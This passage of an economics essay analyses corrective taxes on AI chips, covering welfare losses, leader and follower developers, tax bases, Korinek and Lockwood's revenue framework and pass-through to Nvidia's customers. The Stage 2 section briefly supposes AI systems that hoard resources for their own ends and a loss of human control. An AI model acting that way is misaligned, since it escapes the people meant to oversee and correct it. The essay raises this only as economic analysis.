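| Total | | $487.50 million | 45,000 | $360.94 million |

Even at the best possible rate, the tax cuts the welfare loss by only 26 per cent. Half of the chips that buyers give up would have gone to laboratories that harm nobody, and only one in eight would have gone to a frontier developer. Charging each group for its own harm would remove the whole loss, and a $30,000 tax on frontier developers alone would remove 92 per cent of it.

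The single rate could also easily be set too high. A finance ministry that took the simple average of the three harms would charge $11,667, and the welfare loss would rise to about $507 million, more than with no tax at all. In this example, any single rate on all buyers above $11,250 is worse than no tax. If laboratories were exempt, the best single rate for the remaining buyers would be $11,250, and it would achieve exactly twice the improvement of the $5,625 tax on everyone, provided that no frontier developer could pass itself off as a laboratory.

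Nobody has good estimates of how strongly different groups of chip buyers respond to prices, so the real weights are unknown. But if a 1 per cent rise in price makes every group cut its purchases by the same percentage, each group's weight is its share of purchases. Under that assumption, if a fraction *s* of the chips bought do harm *e* each and the rest do none, the best single tax is *s* × *e*. With the straight-line demand of the example, this tax removes a fraction *s* of the welfare loss.

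Based on the estimates of chip use, the best chip tax would remove roughly 38 per cent of the loss if all chip use by the five frontier developers is equally harmful and no other use is harmful. If only the final training runs do harm, the tax would remove about 2 per cent and would hardly be worth collecting. Both figures are too high if frontier developers care less about price than other buyers do, which seems likely for companies in a race.

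Chips may become a better proxy as frontier developers take a growing share of the supply. In an illustration that it calls naïve, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80 per cent within five years. More recent figures also suggest that their share is rising. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The share cannot keep rising for ever, and a good part of the two companies' growth may be in inference. But each year that the share rises, a critic who relies on the 2025 figures has a weaker case.

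### The first developer and the followers

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but the harm from training an AI model depends on what other developers have already done. If a company trains the first model that can break into a power grid's control systems without expert help, it creates a new danger. A rival that trains a similar model a year later adds to that danger, because its safeguards might also fail, but it probably adds less.

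Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each use 100,000 chips. The first opens up a new danger and adds $2 billion of expected harm, or $20,000 per chip. The second follows it and adds $200 million, or $2,000 per chip. A tax at the average, $11,000 per chip, would collect $1.1 billion from each company, which is $900 million too little from the first and $900 million too much from the second.

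Followers may also need fewer chips than the leader did to reach the same capabilities. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip some of the leader's experiments by reading publications, picking up rumours, training on the output of the leader's model, or studying its behaviour to work out how it was built. Knowing that something is possible also helps them focus their efforts. If followers can skip many experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

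When a company catches up with a leading AI developer using fewer chips, part of the harm it causes comes from the leader's earlier work. The leader's chips contribute to more harm than the leader causes directly, and the follower can do more than its chip count suggests. A per-chip tax therefore misprices the harm from both companies.

A follower can also do more harm per chip than the first developer. The first developer might let only a few trusted customers use its model, while a follower might publish a similar model for anyone to download and alter. The follower could then be responsible for most of the misuse. A follower close behind also gives the first developer a reason to hurry. So it is safer to conclude only that harm per chip varies widely among frontier developers.

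If danger arrives in jumps, when a model crosses some threshold of ability, uncertainty about where the threshold lies spreads the expected harm over many chips instead of assigning it all to one. Suppose that a capability with an expected harm of $1 billion will appear when a developer has somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, with every number in that range equally likely. Each chip in the range then adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the capability, or $10,000 of expected harm, so a flat tax works well there. It works badly for a university with 500 chips, whose next chip brings the world no closer to the threshold. Unlike a tax on each chip sold, a tax that rises with the compute in a training run would distinguish between the university and the developer.

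### What a charge at purchase misses

The buyer pays a chip tax only once, so the tax has no effect on which jobs the owner later runs. An owner who has paid $5,625 in tax gets none of it back by running weather forecasts instead of more profitable frontier training.

Chips last for years, and their use can change completely. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had signed a series of deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing on GPUs owned by SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. A government that had tried to estimate the harm from xAI's chips in advance would have assessed the wrong developer. Such mismatches are common because hyperscalers rent out much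 of the compute they own.

The tax raises the rental price of chips by the same amount for a frontier developer as for a biologist who needs the same chip. Higher prices for new chips also give owners a reason to keep old ones running longer, so computing would fall by less than chip sales.

Faivre and Cen describe a similar choice for electricity. A tax on the power a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages it to make its demand steadier. A chip tax resembles the tax on reserved capacity. It discourages firms from holding computing power, but firms that already hold it have a strong reason to use it fully.

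The tax would miss chips sold before it began, but their share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly. If the world's stock of computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and few old chips are retired, they would make up 40 per cent of the stock after one year and 16 per cent after two.

Charging for use would still not be enough if every use were taxed at the same rate. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may cause serious damage, which society learns about only gradually. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as the danger looks less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that bear only part of the damage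 do not adopt it at the best pace. A uniform rule for all sectors helps, but it does not generally bring about the best outcome, because the damage differs between sectors and a rule strict enough for the risky ones holds back the safe ones.

The result is similar to Diamond's, but in a setting where the harm is uncertain and people can learn about it. It supports a uniform tax over no tax, which critics of the chip tax sometimes overlook. But the danger in the economic model comes from using the technology, and a good part of the catastrophic risk from frontier AI may come from developing it. For that part, the relevant differences are between developers, and we could not identify them by knowing which sector uses an AI model.

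### Per chip, per unit of performance or per dollar

A government could tax AI chips by number, by computing performance or by price. These taxes would not be equivalent because chips vary a great deal, and buyers and manufacturers would take advantage of the differences between chips.

In 1976, the economist Yoram Barzel explained that a fixed tax on each item leaves most of a product's qualities untaxed, which gives sellers a reason to improve those qualities. His test case was cigarettes, where a fixed tax on each packet makes better cigarettes cheaper relative to worse ones.

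Buyers of AI chips care most about speed. Suppose a small chip costs $10,000 and a large one costs $40,000 and does four times as much computing. Without a tax, a unit of performance costs $10,000 on either chip. A flat tax of $5,600 per chip raises that cost to $15,600 on the small chip but only $11,400 on the large one. Buyers switch to the large chip, the government collects a quarter as much tax for the same computing, and the harm may hardly change. The table compares the three methods, with rates set so that the large chip's tax is initially the same under each.

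| Chip (invented) | Price | Performance | $5,600 per chip | $1,400 per unit of performance | 14% of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10,000 | 1 | $5,600 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Large | $40,000 | 4 | $5,600 | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| Large, after its price halves | $20,000 | 4 | $5,600 | $5,600 | $2,800 |
| Later model, twice as fast | $40,000 | 8 | $5,600 | $11,200 | $5,600 |

The flat charge works worst for the small chips at the top of the table, because it takes the largest share of their price, and the least dangerous buyers may well prefer small chips. The tax on the price treats small and large chips alike, but it falls when chips become cheaper and rises with the seller's profit margin. It also can't be calculated for chips that a company designs for its own data centres, because they have no sale price.

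Computing power per chip is already rising fast enough to weaken a flat tax on each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. Such a tax would have fallen by more than a sixth per unit of computing power in three months. Large buyers can also choose among chip designs. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its work to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's or AMD's chips. If the tax unit were badly chosen, Anthropic could shift work towards whichever chips were undertaxed.

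Charging for performance is the best of the three if the aim is to follow computing power, but performance has no single measure. A common one is peak speed, the maximum number of simple calculations a chip can do per second. A tax on peak speed would charge the same for Nvidia's H800 as for its H100, yet Denain and Wu note that the H800 is worse at moving data to and from memory and between chips. A measure can also become a worse guide to what people use chips for. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew nearly twice as much as its capacity for 8-bit calculation, a standard measure of chip speed that grew 2.6-fold. Under a fixed tax on 8-bit speed, the tax per unit of agents' work would have fallen by more than 40 per cent within the year. Barzel's point applies again, since manufacturers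 would have a reason to improve whatever the tax did not measure.

The rate would also need regular revision. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that pace, a fixed charge per unit of performance would rise from 14 per cent of a chip's price to about 24 per cent after two years and 52 per cent after five. Whether it should rise this way depends on where the danger comes from. If a given amount of computing becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, a heavier charge may be right. If the danger comes mainly from being ahead of everyone else, the charge per unit should fall, because the same amount of computing matters less each year as the largest training runs grow.

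## What Korinek and other economists say about taxing AI inputs

Most economists who have written about taxing the inputs to AI wanted to know how a government should raise money once machines do much of the work, or how it could protect wages. They were not trying to price the harms of frontier models. Critics of chip taxes often quote their answers. If those answers ruled out every tax on inputs, they would also rule out a corrective chip tax.

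The best-known analysis is by Korinek and Lockwood. It starts with a distinction between two parts of an investor's profit.

### Normal returns and rents

The normal return is the minimum profit, allowing for risk, that investors need to make an investment. Rent is any profit above that. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on the normal return discourages investment, while a tax on rent does not.

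A government could tax the rent without taxing the normal return by letting investors deduct the full cost of the chips at once. As an invented example, suppose investors will buy $100,000 of chips only if they expect to get back at least $108,000 a year later, when the chips are worn out. If the chips bring in $130,000, the normal return is $8,000 and the rent is $22,000. If the government taxes receipts at 30 per cent and allows the full deduction, it in effect pays $30,000 of the cost. The investors put in $70,000 and keep $91,000. If the chips had brought in only $108,000, the investors would have kept $75,600, which is still 8 per cent more than they put in. The tax therefore gives them no reason to cancel the purchase.

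A 20 per cent chip tax, by contrast, raises the cost of the same chips to $120,000, so investors who expect to get back $108,000 no longer buy them. The tax falls on every chip, including those that earn no rent.

Korinek and Lockwood mention two difficulties with taxing only rent. The government has to share investors' losses as well as their gains, which is hard to arrange. And a very high profit may be the reward for a risk that turned out well rather than rent.

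For today's economies, they recommend raising most revenue from labour income and consumption. They would also tax rents and harms to outsiders, but not the normal return on capital.

### Two stages of an AI economy

Korinek and Lockwood then ask what would change with transformative AI, meaning machines that can do nearly all economically valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In Stage 1, machines replace most labour, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption.

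Taxes on wages bring in less and less during Stage 1. If capital receives a share α of national income, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε = 0.5, for illustration, a labour tax can raise up to half of output when capital receives a third of income, but less than a tenth when capital receives nine-tenths.

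Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly by taxing consumption, because a constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. If the tax is 25 per cent and savings earn 5 per cent a year, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today or $84 worth next year, so waiting still earns 5 per cent. A 20 per cent tax on capital income would reduce that return to 4 per cent. In their model, a government that taxes the normal return on capital could switch to consumption taxes and make some people better off without making anyone worse off. This result depends on strong assumptions, such as that everyone can borrow freely.

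They make an exception when evasion or other practical problems limit the consumption tax and ownership of capital is very unequal. Some tax on the normal return is then worthwhile even in Stage 1, since a very small one redistributes income with almost no loss of investment.

With this framework they sort the main proposals for taxing AI:

| Proposal | What the tax falls on | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
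|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Capital | Mainly Stage 2 |
| Robot tax | Capital | Mainly Stage 2, on robots that AI systems own |
| Token tax | Consumption, if businesses are exempt | Stage 1 |
| Robot services tax | Consumption | Stage 1 |
| Digital services tax | Consumption | Stage 1 |

A chip tax counts as a compute tax in this scheme, and it would make AI infrastructure more expensive during Stage 1, when the government could raise the same money from consumers. They recommend exempting AI development from compute taxes and taxing autonomous AI systems. That makes sense for raising revenue, but a tax meant to price the dangers of frontier AI would have to do nearly the opposite, because much of the danger may come from development.

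### A tax on AI systems that own capital

By Stage 2, taxing human consumption no longer brings in enough revenue. This might happen because a few owners of AI companies already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, or because AI systems accumulate resources for their own ends. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes more now, people can consume more now, but the tree grows more slowly.

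In their model an AI system owns all the capital, *K*. Over a year this becomes *AK*, which includes both output and what is left of the original capital. The AI system spends part of it on its own purposes and keeps a fraction γ, which in this model does not depend on the tax. The government then takes a share τ of what remains and gives it to people to consume. Consumption *c* in year *t*, and capital in the following year, are therefore

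*c*ₜ = τγ*AK*ₜ  and  *K*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − τ)γ*AK*ₜ

The government wants to maximise people's satisfaction over time, which the model measures as the sum of βᵗ ln *c*ₜ over all years. Here β is the discount factor, the weight people give to satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. Since capital grows by the factor (1 − τ)γ*A* each year, the only parts of the sum that depend on the tax are

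ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The first term rises with the tax because people get a larger share each year. The second falls because there is less capital to share later. The best rate is where a small increase in the tax adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

1/τ = β / [(1 − β)(1 − τ)], which gives τ = 1 − β

If people discount the future by 4 per cent a year, β is 0.96 and the best tax is 4 per cent a year. A 10 per cent tax would give people 2.5 times as much at first, but after about 14 years they would have less than under the 4 per cent tax, and the gap would keep widening.

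The best rate does not depend on how productive the AI system is, because the model measures satisfaction with a logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood also try a case in which people are less willing to accept low consumption now for high consumption later. In that case, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent if the capital the AI system keeps would grow by 20 per cent a year before tax.

None of this gives a rate for a tax on chip sales. The 4 per cent is an annual charge on everything the AI system has left, including its capital, whereas a chip buyer would pay once. The model also leaves out harm to outsiders, so its rate would be the same however dangerous the AI system was.

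Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, comments on a draft of the paper and separates two versions of Stage 2. If people still control the AI systems, he is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital. He argues that the economy would be so rich that some lost investment would hardly matter, and that taxing the owners might help other people accept the economic system as legitimate. Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this legitimacy argument for taxing AI wealth, though it supports a tax on profits or dividends as much as a tax on chips. If people have lost control, Weinzierl asks why the AI systems would allow anyone to tax them.

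His question also implies that a corrective tax meant to reduce the risk of losing control has to come well before Stage 2, because by then people will have either kept control or lost it.

### Two footnotes

Korinek and Lockwood limit their analysis to revenue in their first footnote, setting aside taxes that steer innovation or make developers pay for harm. They refer readers to work by Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones on social harms and existential risk. Their advice to avoid compute taxes in Stage 1 is therefore about raising money, and a critic who cites it against a tax on catastrophic risk is applying it to a subject they deliberately left out.

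In footnote 22 they distinguish the owners of compute from the companies that produce it. If a chip maker earns large rents, for example because it has a monopoly, they consider taxing those rents an efficient way to raise revenue. The tax would have to fall on profit above the normal return. A company that keeps 70 per cent of that profit still does best by charging the price that maximizes the total, so the tax gives it no reason to change its prices or sell fewer chips. A fixed charge on each chip adds to the cost of every sale, so it can change both prices and the number of chips sold. Some of that charge may come out of the chip maker's rents, but how much depends on how sellers respond.

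Korinek (2020), in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, also warns that taxing away all monopoly profits would leave nobody with a reason to design the next product, because some of those profits pay for research that a company has already done.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

Diamond and Mirrlees proved in their 1971 theorem on production efficiency that, under certain conditions, an economy should produce as much as it can from its resources, even if the government can raise money only from taxes that discourage something useful. A tax on inputs prevents the economy from doing so.

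Suppose, with invented figures, that a translation company can do a year's work with either a $30,000 chip or $33,000 of staff time. Without a tax, it buys the chip. A $6,000 chip tax raises the chip's cost to $36,000, so the company uses staff instead. The same translations now use $3,000 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing from the company. If the government had taxed customers' purchases of translations instead, the company would still have bought the chip and the government would have raised revenue.

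One condition is that the government can tax every final good and every kind of labour at a separate rate, so it never needs an input tax to change what people pay or earn. Firms must also be competitive and have no untaxed pure profits, and production must not harm outsiders.

Albrecht accepts that a compute tax would slow automation. He objects that GPUs and data centres are intermediate goods, which people want only for the services they help produce, and that a government could tax those services when consumers buy them. In *The future of tax policy*, a shorter article for policymakers, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. They think a steel tax would have slowed the growth that pays for public services.

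### Inputs that harm outsiders

If the translation company's $30,000 chip also does $6,000 of harm to outsiders, using the chip costs society $36,000, while using staff costs $33,000. The $6,000 tax still makes the company switch to staff, but the switch now saves society $3,000. The company's own costs are the same with or without the harm, so whether the tax wastes resources or saves them depends entirely on the harm.

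In 1975, Agnar Sandmo showed how a government should tax a good that harms outsiders when it must also raise money from taxes that distort people's choices. The harm adds a separate term to the best tax on that good and does not appear in the tax formulas for other goods. The government can therefore tax the harmful good directly, without also adjusting its taxes on the goods people buy with it or in place of it.

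Sandmo studied a harmful good that consumers buy. In 1996, Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder extended the analysis to polluting inputs that businesses buy. The best tax on such an input includes nothing for raising revenue, as Diamond and Mirrlees would predict, but it still includes a correction for the harm. In their model, that correction is usually somewhat smaller than the harm, because the tax makes goods more expensive, which further discourages work when wages are already taxed. For example, if raising a dollar of revenue costs the economy $1.25, the best tax on a chip that does $6,000 of harm is $4,800.

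A carbon tax works in the same way. It falls largely on coal and gas that companies burn to make other things, yet economists who accept the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem commonly support it. The comparison with steel doesn't weaken the case for such taxes, because a tax on the smoke from steelworks might have been a good idea even though a tax on steel to pay for pensions would have been a bad one.

The theorem therefore doesn't count against a corrective chip tax unless the critic also shows that chips do no net harm to outsiders. Albrecht argues that chips may benefit outsiders on balance. If he is right, the corrective tax is unjustified for that reason, and the theorem adds little to the case against it.

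The theorem is more useful as a warning about badly targeted taxes. In the earlier example with three groups of buyers, the best single tax was $5,625 per chip, and it cost laboratories whose chips did no harm about $63 million in worthwhile purchases. For those laboratories, it was only a tax on a productive input, and it caused the kind of loss that Diamond and Mirrlees describe. A government that raised the rate above the harm to collect more revenue would cause the same kind of loss among all buyers.

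### Steering technology towards workers

Korinek has also argued, with Joseph Stiglitz, that giving up some production efficiency can be justified even when nobody outside the market suffers direct harm. In their simplest case, where a government can redistribute income at no cost, it should favour whatever technology produces the most and compensate the losers. If redistribution is costly, it may be better to accept somewhat lower output in return for technology that leaves workers with higher wages.

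According to Korinek and Stiglitz, how good an innovation is for workers depends on whether it makes labour more useful or replaces it, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much labour goes into the goods concerned. They apply this framework to robot taxes, among other things, and Korinek and Lockwood think similar reasoning holds for taxes on compute and tokens.

A chip tax would be a very imprecise way to steer how AI is used. A hospital might use a chip to help nurses read scans, and a call centre might use the same model of chip to replace its staff, but the tax would raise the cost of both projects equally. It would favour workers only if chips mostly replaced labour, and even then a tax or subsidy tied to particular uses would probably do better.

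Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as machines reduce the value of labour, the benefits of steering rise at first but fall past a critical point, after which the government should rely more on redistribution. They call for a "dual approach" that steers technology in the short term while governments build new systems for the long term. Korinek's work therefore favours a compute tax to protect wages while most people still have jobs and, much later, one to raise revenue from AI-owned capital.

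Simon Johnson supports a compute tax to slow automation, a position closest to the steering argument. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who want to slow job losses and other disruption by making computing more expensive, and those who want a tax base that will survive the decline of labour. Slowing automation might also reduce the risks from frontier AI, but Johnson's aim is no guide to the right tax rate for reducing those risks.

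### How large a robot tax should be

Two groups of economists have calculated the best tax on robots for a government that cares about wages. Their work is the closest thing to an estimate of the steering part of a chip tax.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. The government can see how much people earn but not what kinds of work they could do. Highly paid workers can therefore qualify for support meant for low earners by working only a few hours, which limits how generous that support can be. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes working less to qualify less attractive and lets the government give more support to routine workers. The Diamond–Mirrlees theorem fails in the model because the government cannot tax the two kinds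 of labour at different rates when they earn the same amount.

When the model is fitted to American data, the best robot tax is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the next, 0.6 per cent in the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax helps older workers who chose routine jobs before automation became cheap and can no longer retrain. Younger people can still choose other work, and a promise to protect routine jobs would discourage them from doing so. The government has to commit to this schedule, because in every later decade it would be tempted to bring the tax back for workers who had already chosen their jobs.

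Automation raises total output and total tax revenue in the model. The model therefore does not support Bill Gates's reason for a robot tax, which was to make up for the tax revenue lost when robots replace workers.

The tax falls to zero because the older workers retire and later generations choose their own occupations. Rebelo and colleagues compare their result with a 2014 model by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, in which the best tax on equipment rises over time. That model has no technical progress, and workers in it do not choose their skills. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, robots increase the wages of the better-paid group. If frontier AI instead mainly replaced programmers and lawyers, it might narrow the wage gap, and the same reasoning could justify a subsidy.

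Costinot and Werning (2022) show in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that, under general assumptions about markets, the best tax on robots depends mainly on how robots change wages at different points of the income distribution. They show this without modelling in detail how robots and workers produce things together. In one of their formulas, they pair a small change in the robot tax with a change in income tax that keeps the distribution of well-being the same, so they can calculate a rate without deciding how much society should care about inequality.

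Costinot and Werning took the effect of robots on wages from a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that each additional industrial robot per 1,000 American workers between 1990 and 2007 lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent. In the April 2022 version of their paper, Costinot and Werning put the best tax between 3.78 and 6.42 per cent. The journal version gives a lower range, from 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

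If the journal's range applied to AI chips, the tax on a $30,000 chip would be between $300 and $1,110. But there is little reason to think it does, because the evidence comes from machines used in factories before 2008, and AI affects very different jobs. Costinot and Werning show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. Dizikes explains that once an economy has many robots, each additional one may have less effect on wages.

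These low rates are evidence against a large chip tax meant to protect wages. They do not show how large a corrective tax should be, because neither model includes cyberattacks or catastrophes.

### Taxes on workers and on machines

American tax law already favours machines over workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo measured this bias in 2020. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective tax on labour is now 25.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on software and equipment. The three economists argue that this gap has led companies to automate work even where machines had little or no advantage over people.

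Suppose a worker will do a job for $80 after tax and a machine can do it for $100 before tax (both figures are invented). If the two rates applied to the whole cost of each method, the employer would pay about $107 for the worker and $105 for the machine. The employer would choose the machine, even though it uses $20 more of society's resources.

This is the distortion behind Brynjolfsson's comparison of workers and machines, and Albrecht has a good case for removing it before adding a new tax. A tax on AI chips alone would correct only a small part of it, because the low rate applies to software and equipment in general. A government could address the distortion more directly by lowering taxes on labour or ending tax breaks for equipment.

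Restrepo helped show that the tax system encourages too much automation, but when he spoke to the Wall Street Journal about a compute tax, he stressed the useful work that AI already does. These views are compatible, since someone can want workers and machines to be taxed equally without wanting a special tax on the computing used to develop new drugs.

Weinzierl would focus on the displaced workers. He doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be enough to help societies through the change, and suggests large wage subsidies instead, including for work that pays little today but gives people a sense of purpose. A chip tax could help fund these subsidies, but so could a consumption tax, which would not hamper production the way a chip tax would.

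### Korinek's position from 2019 to 2026

*Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Korinek, 2019) describes harms, such as discrimination and a loss of human autonomy, that AI systems impose on society when they pursue narrow market value. A year later, in an essay on the vanishing labour market, Korinek called externalities "an ideal target for taxation" because taxing them both raises money and makes the economy more efficient.

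The same essay advises governments to be cautious about taxing physical capital. For robots, Korinek would leave the body untaxed but tax the design and the programs. A company can reuse a design for every copy at no extra cost, and can earn rents if it has a legal monopoly over the design. By the same reasoning, a government would leave the silicon in an AI chip untaxed and tax the excess profits from the chip's design. This approach is very close to footnote 22 of the 2026 paper.

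In 2020, Korinek gave a more radical warning about labour taxes than anything in his recent work. If wages fell so low that they barely kept workers alive, he argued, a tax on wages would reduce the number of workers, just as a tax on machines reduces the number of machines. Both taxes would make the whole economy poorer.

In January 2026 Korinek and Lockwood advised governments not to tax AI's capital assets in the short term, but to stay flexible in case AI systems later become the main source of value. In May Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that the compute tax had become "much more mainstream", a comment on its popularity. Neither the 2020 essay nor the two publications with Lockwood assess a chip tax set equal to the harm from frontier AI, so neither supporters nor opponents of such a tax can cite these works as evidence that Korinek agrees with them.

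Korinek and Lockwood's working paper lists Korinek's main affiliation as the University of Virginia. It also lists the Brookings Institution and two research networks, the NBER and CEPR. Brookings, which published both 2026 pieces, now lists him as a former nonresident senior fellow. The January article discloses that he served unpaid on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, a company that would pay more for computing under a chip tax. According to the disclosure, Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review the recommendations.

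## How chip sellers and AI developers would respond

The third premise is that buyers and sellers would respond to a chip tax in ways that reduce the harm. Chip sellers could raise their prices, accept lower profits, or both. AI developers could then buy fewer chips, get more out of each one, or cut whatever spending they consider least urgent, which might be safety.

### Who ends up paying

It makes little difference whether the law tells the seller or the buyer to send the money to the treasury. If the seller has to pay, it will try to charge more, and if the buyer has to pay, it will offer less. Pass-through is the share of the tax that appears as a higher price to the buyer. In a competitive market, for a small tax, it is

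pass-through = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If *S* is 2 and *D* is 1, buyers pay two-thirds of the tax. If sellers can supply any number of chips at the same cost, *S* is infinite and buyers pay all of it. The earlier example with frontier developers, inference firms and laboratories assumed this.

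Now suppose that the same three groups buy from a single company, whose chips cost $10,000 each to make. Every $1 off the price brings in eight more sales, and nobody buys at $70,000 or above. If the company charges *p* and pays a tax of *t* on each chip, its profit is

8 × (70,000 − *p*) × (*p* − 10,000 − *t*)

This is largest when *p* is halfway between $70,000 and the company's cost per chip, including the tax:

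*p* = (70,000 + 10,000 + *t*) / 2

Without a tax, the price is $40,000, as before. A tax of $5,625, the best single rate in the competitive version, raises the price by $2,812.50 and cuts sales by 9.4 per cent, from 240,000 chips to 217,500. The company absorbs the other half of the tax because raising the price further would lose it too many sales.

The even split holds only if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If a 1 per cent price rise instead cut sales by the same percentage at every price, the company would always charge a fixed multiple of its cost, in this case four times. The $5,625 tax would then raise the price by $22,500 and cut sales by about 45 per cent. A seller with market power can therefore pass on less than the whole tax or much more, and nobody knows the shape of demand for AI chips well enough to say which.

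In the third case, factory capacity limits supply. Suppose the company's suppliers can make only 200,000 chips. It charges $45,000, the highest price at which it can sell them all. With the tax, it would still like to sell 217,500 chips, so it still sells all 200,000 at $45,000 and earns $5,625 less on each. It would sell fewer only if the tax exceeded $10,000.

| Market (invented) | Price before and after a $5,625 tax | Chips sold before and after | Who pays |
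|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive sellers, cost $40,000 | $40,000 → $45,625 | 240,000 → 195,000 | Buyers |
| One seller, cost $10,000 | $40,000 → $42,812.50 | 240,000 → 217,500 | Half each |
| One seller, factories at their limit | $45,000 → $45,000 | 200,000 → 200,000 | Seller |

In the last row, the government collects $1.125 billion, but the harm does not change. A treasury might still welcome the revenue, since the tax works like the tax on producers' rents that Korinek and Lockwood consider efficient.

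Frontier developers mostly rent their chips, so the tax has to pass through both the chip seller and a cloud company to reach them. If a contract fixes the rent for several years, the cloud company bears, until the contract ends, whatever the chip seller passed on. Chips are also only one of the costs of computing. If they made up half the cost of a data centre, a 7 per cent rise in their price would raise the total by 3.5 per cent.

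### Nvidia's margins and the limits on supply

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, was 74.8 per cent. At that margin, $40,000 of sales costs about $10,000 to produce, as in the single-seller example. Overheads such as research cost $9.2 billion, which left an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 per cent of revenue. Nvidia could therefore absorb a tax of several thousand dollars per chip, but it may still prefer to pass the tax on.

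The margin also gives a rough idea of how sensitive Nvidia's customers are to price. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, with no limit on supply, has a margin equal to 1 divided by *D*. A margin of 75 per cent therefore implies that a 1 per cent price rise would cut Nvidia's sales by about 1.3 per cent. Some of the lost customers would switch to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs. A general chip tax would cover those too, so total chip sales should respond less to price than Nvidia's do.

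There is little direct evidence on how buyers respond to price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These figures do not show how many more chips Anthropic would have bought at a lower price, because demand was growing for other reasons over the same period. Still, a company whose spending grows this fast might buy almost as many chips after a 7 per cent price rise.

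Supply was still tight in November 2026. Epoch AI said demand for AI chips continued to outstrip supply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. These conditions are close to the third case, in which a moderate tax reduces the seller's profit without changing the number of chips.

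The limit is rising quickly, though. Nvidia's revenue rose 20 per cent in one quarter and 103 per cent in a year. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. Nvidia would have a strong reason to sell the chips it has already committed to buy, whatever the tax. But it would take the tax into account when deciding how much capacity to order next, and the outcome would then be closer to the ordinary single-seller case. A chip tax might therefore barely affect sales in its first year but still reduce them in its third.

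### When a markup already restricts sales

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan objected that a corrective tax can make things worse when the seller has market power. Such a seller already keeps its price above cost and sells less than a competitive industry would. A tax cuts sales further, and society loses the value of those sales minus their cost.

In the single-seller example, a buyer who drops out valued the chip at a little over $40,000, and it would have cost $10,000 to make. Losing that sale costs society the markup of $30,000, so it is worth losing only if the chip would have done more than $30,000 of harm. The chips that buyers give up would have done $5,625 of harm on average. The full effect of the tax, in millions of dollars, is:

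| Who gains or loses (invented) | Effect of the $5,625 tax |
|---|---|
| Chip company | −$1,287 million |
| Chip buyers | −$643 million |
| Government | +$1,223 million |
| Outsiders | +$127 million |
| Total | −$580 million |

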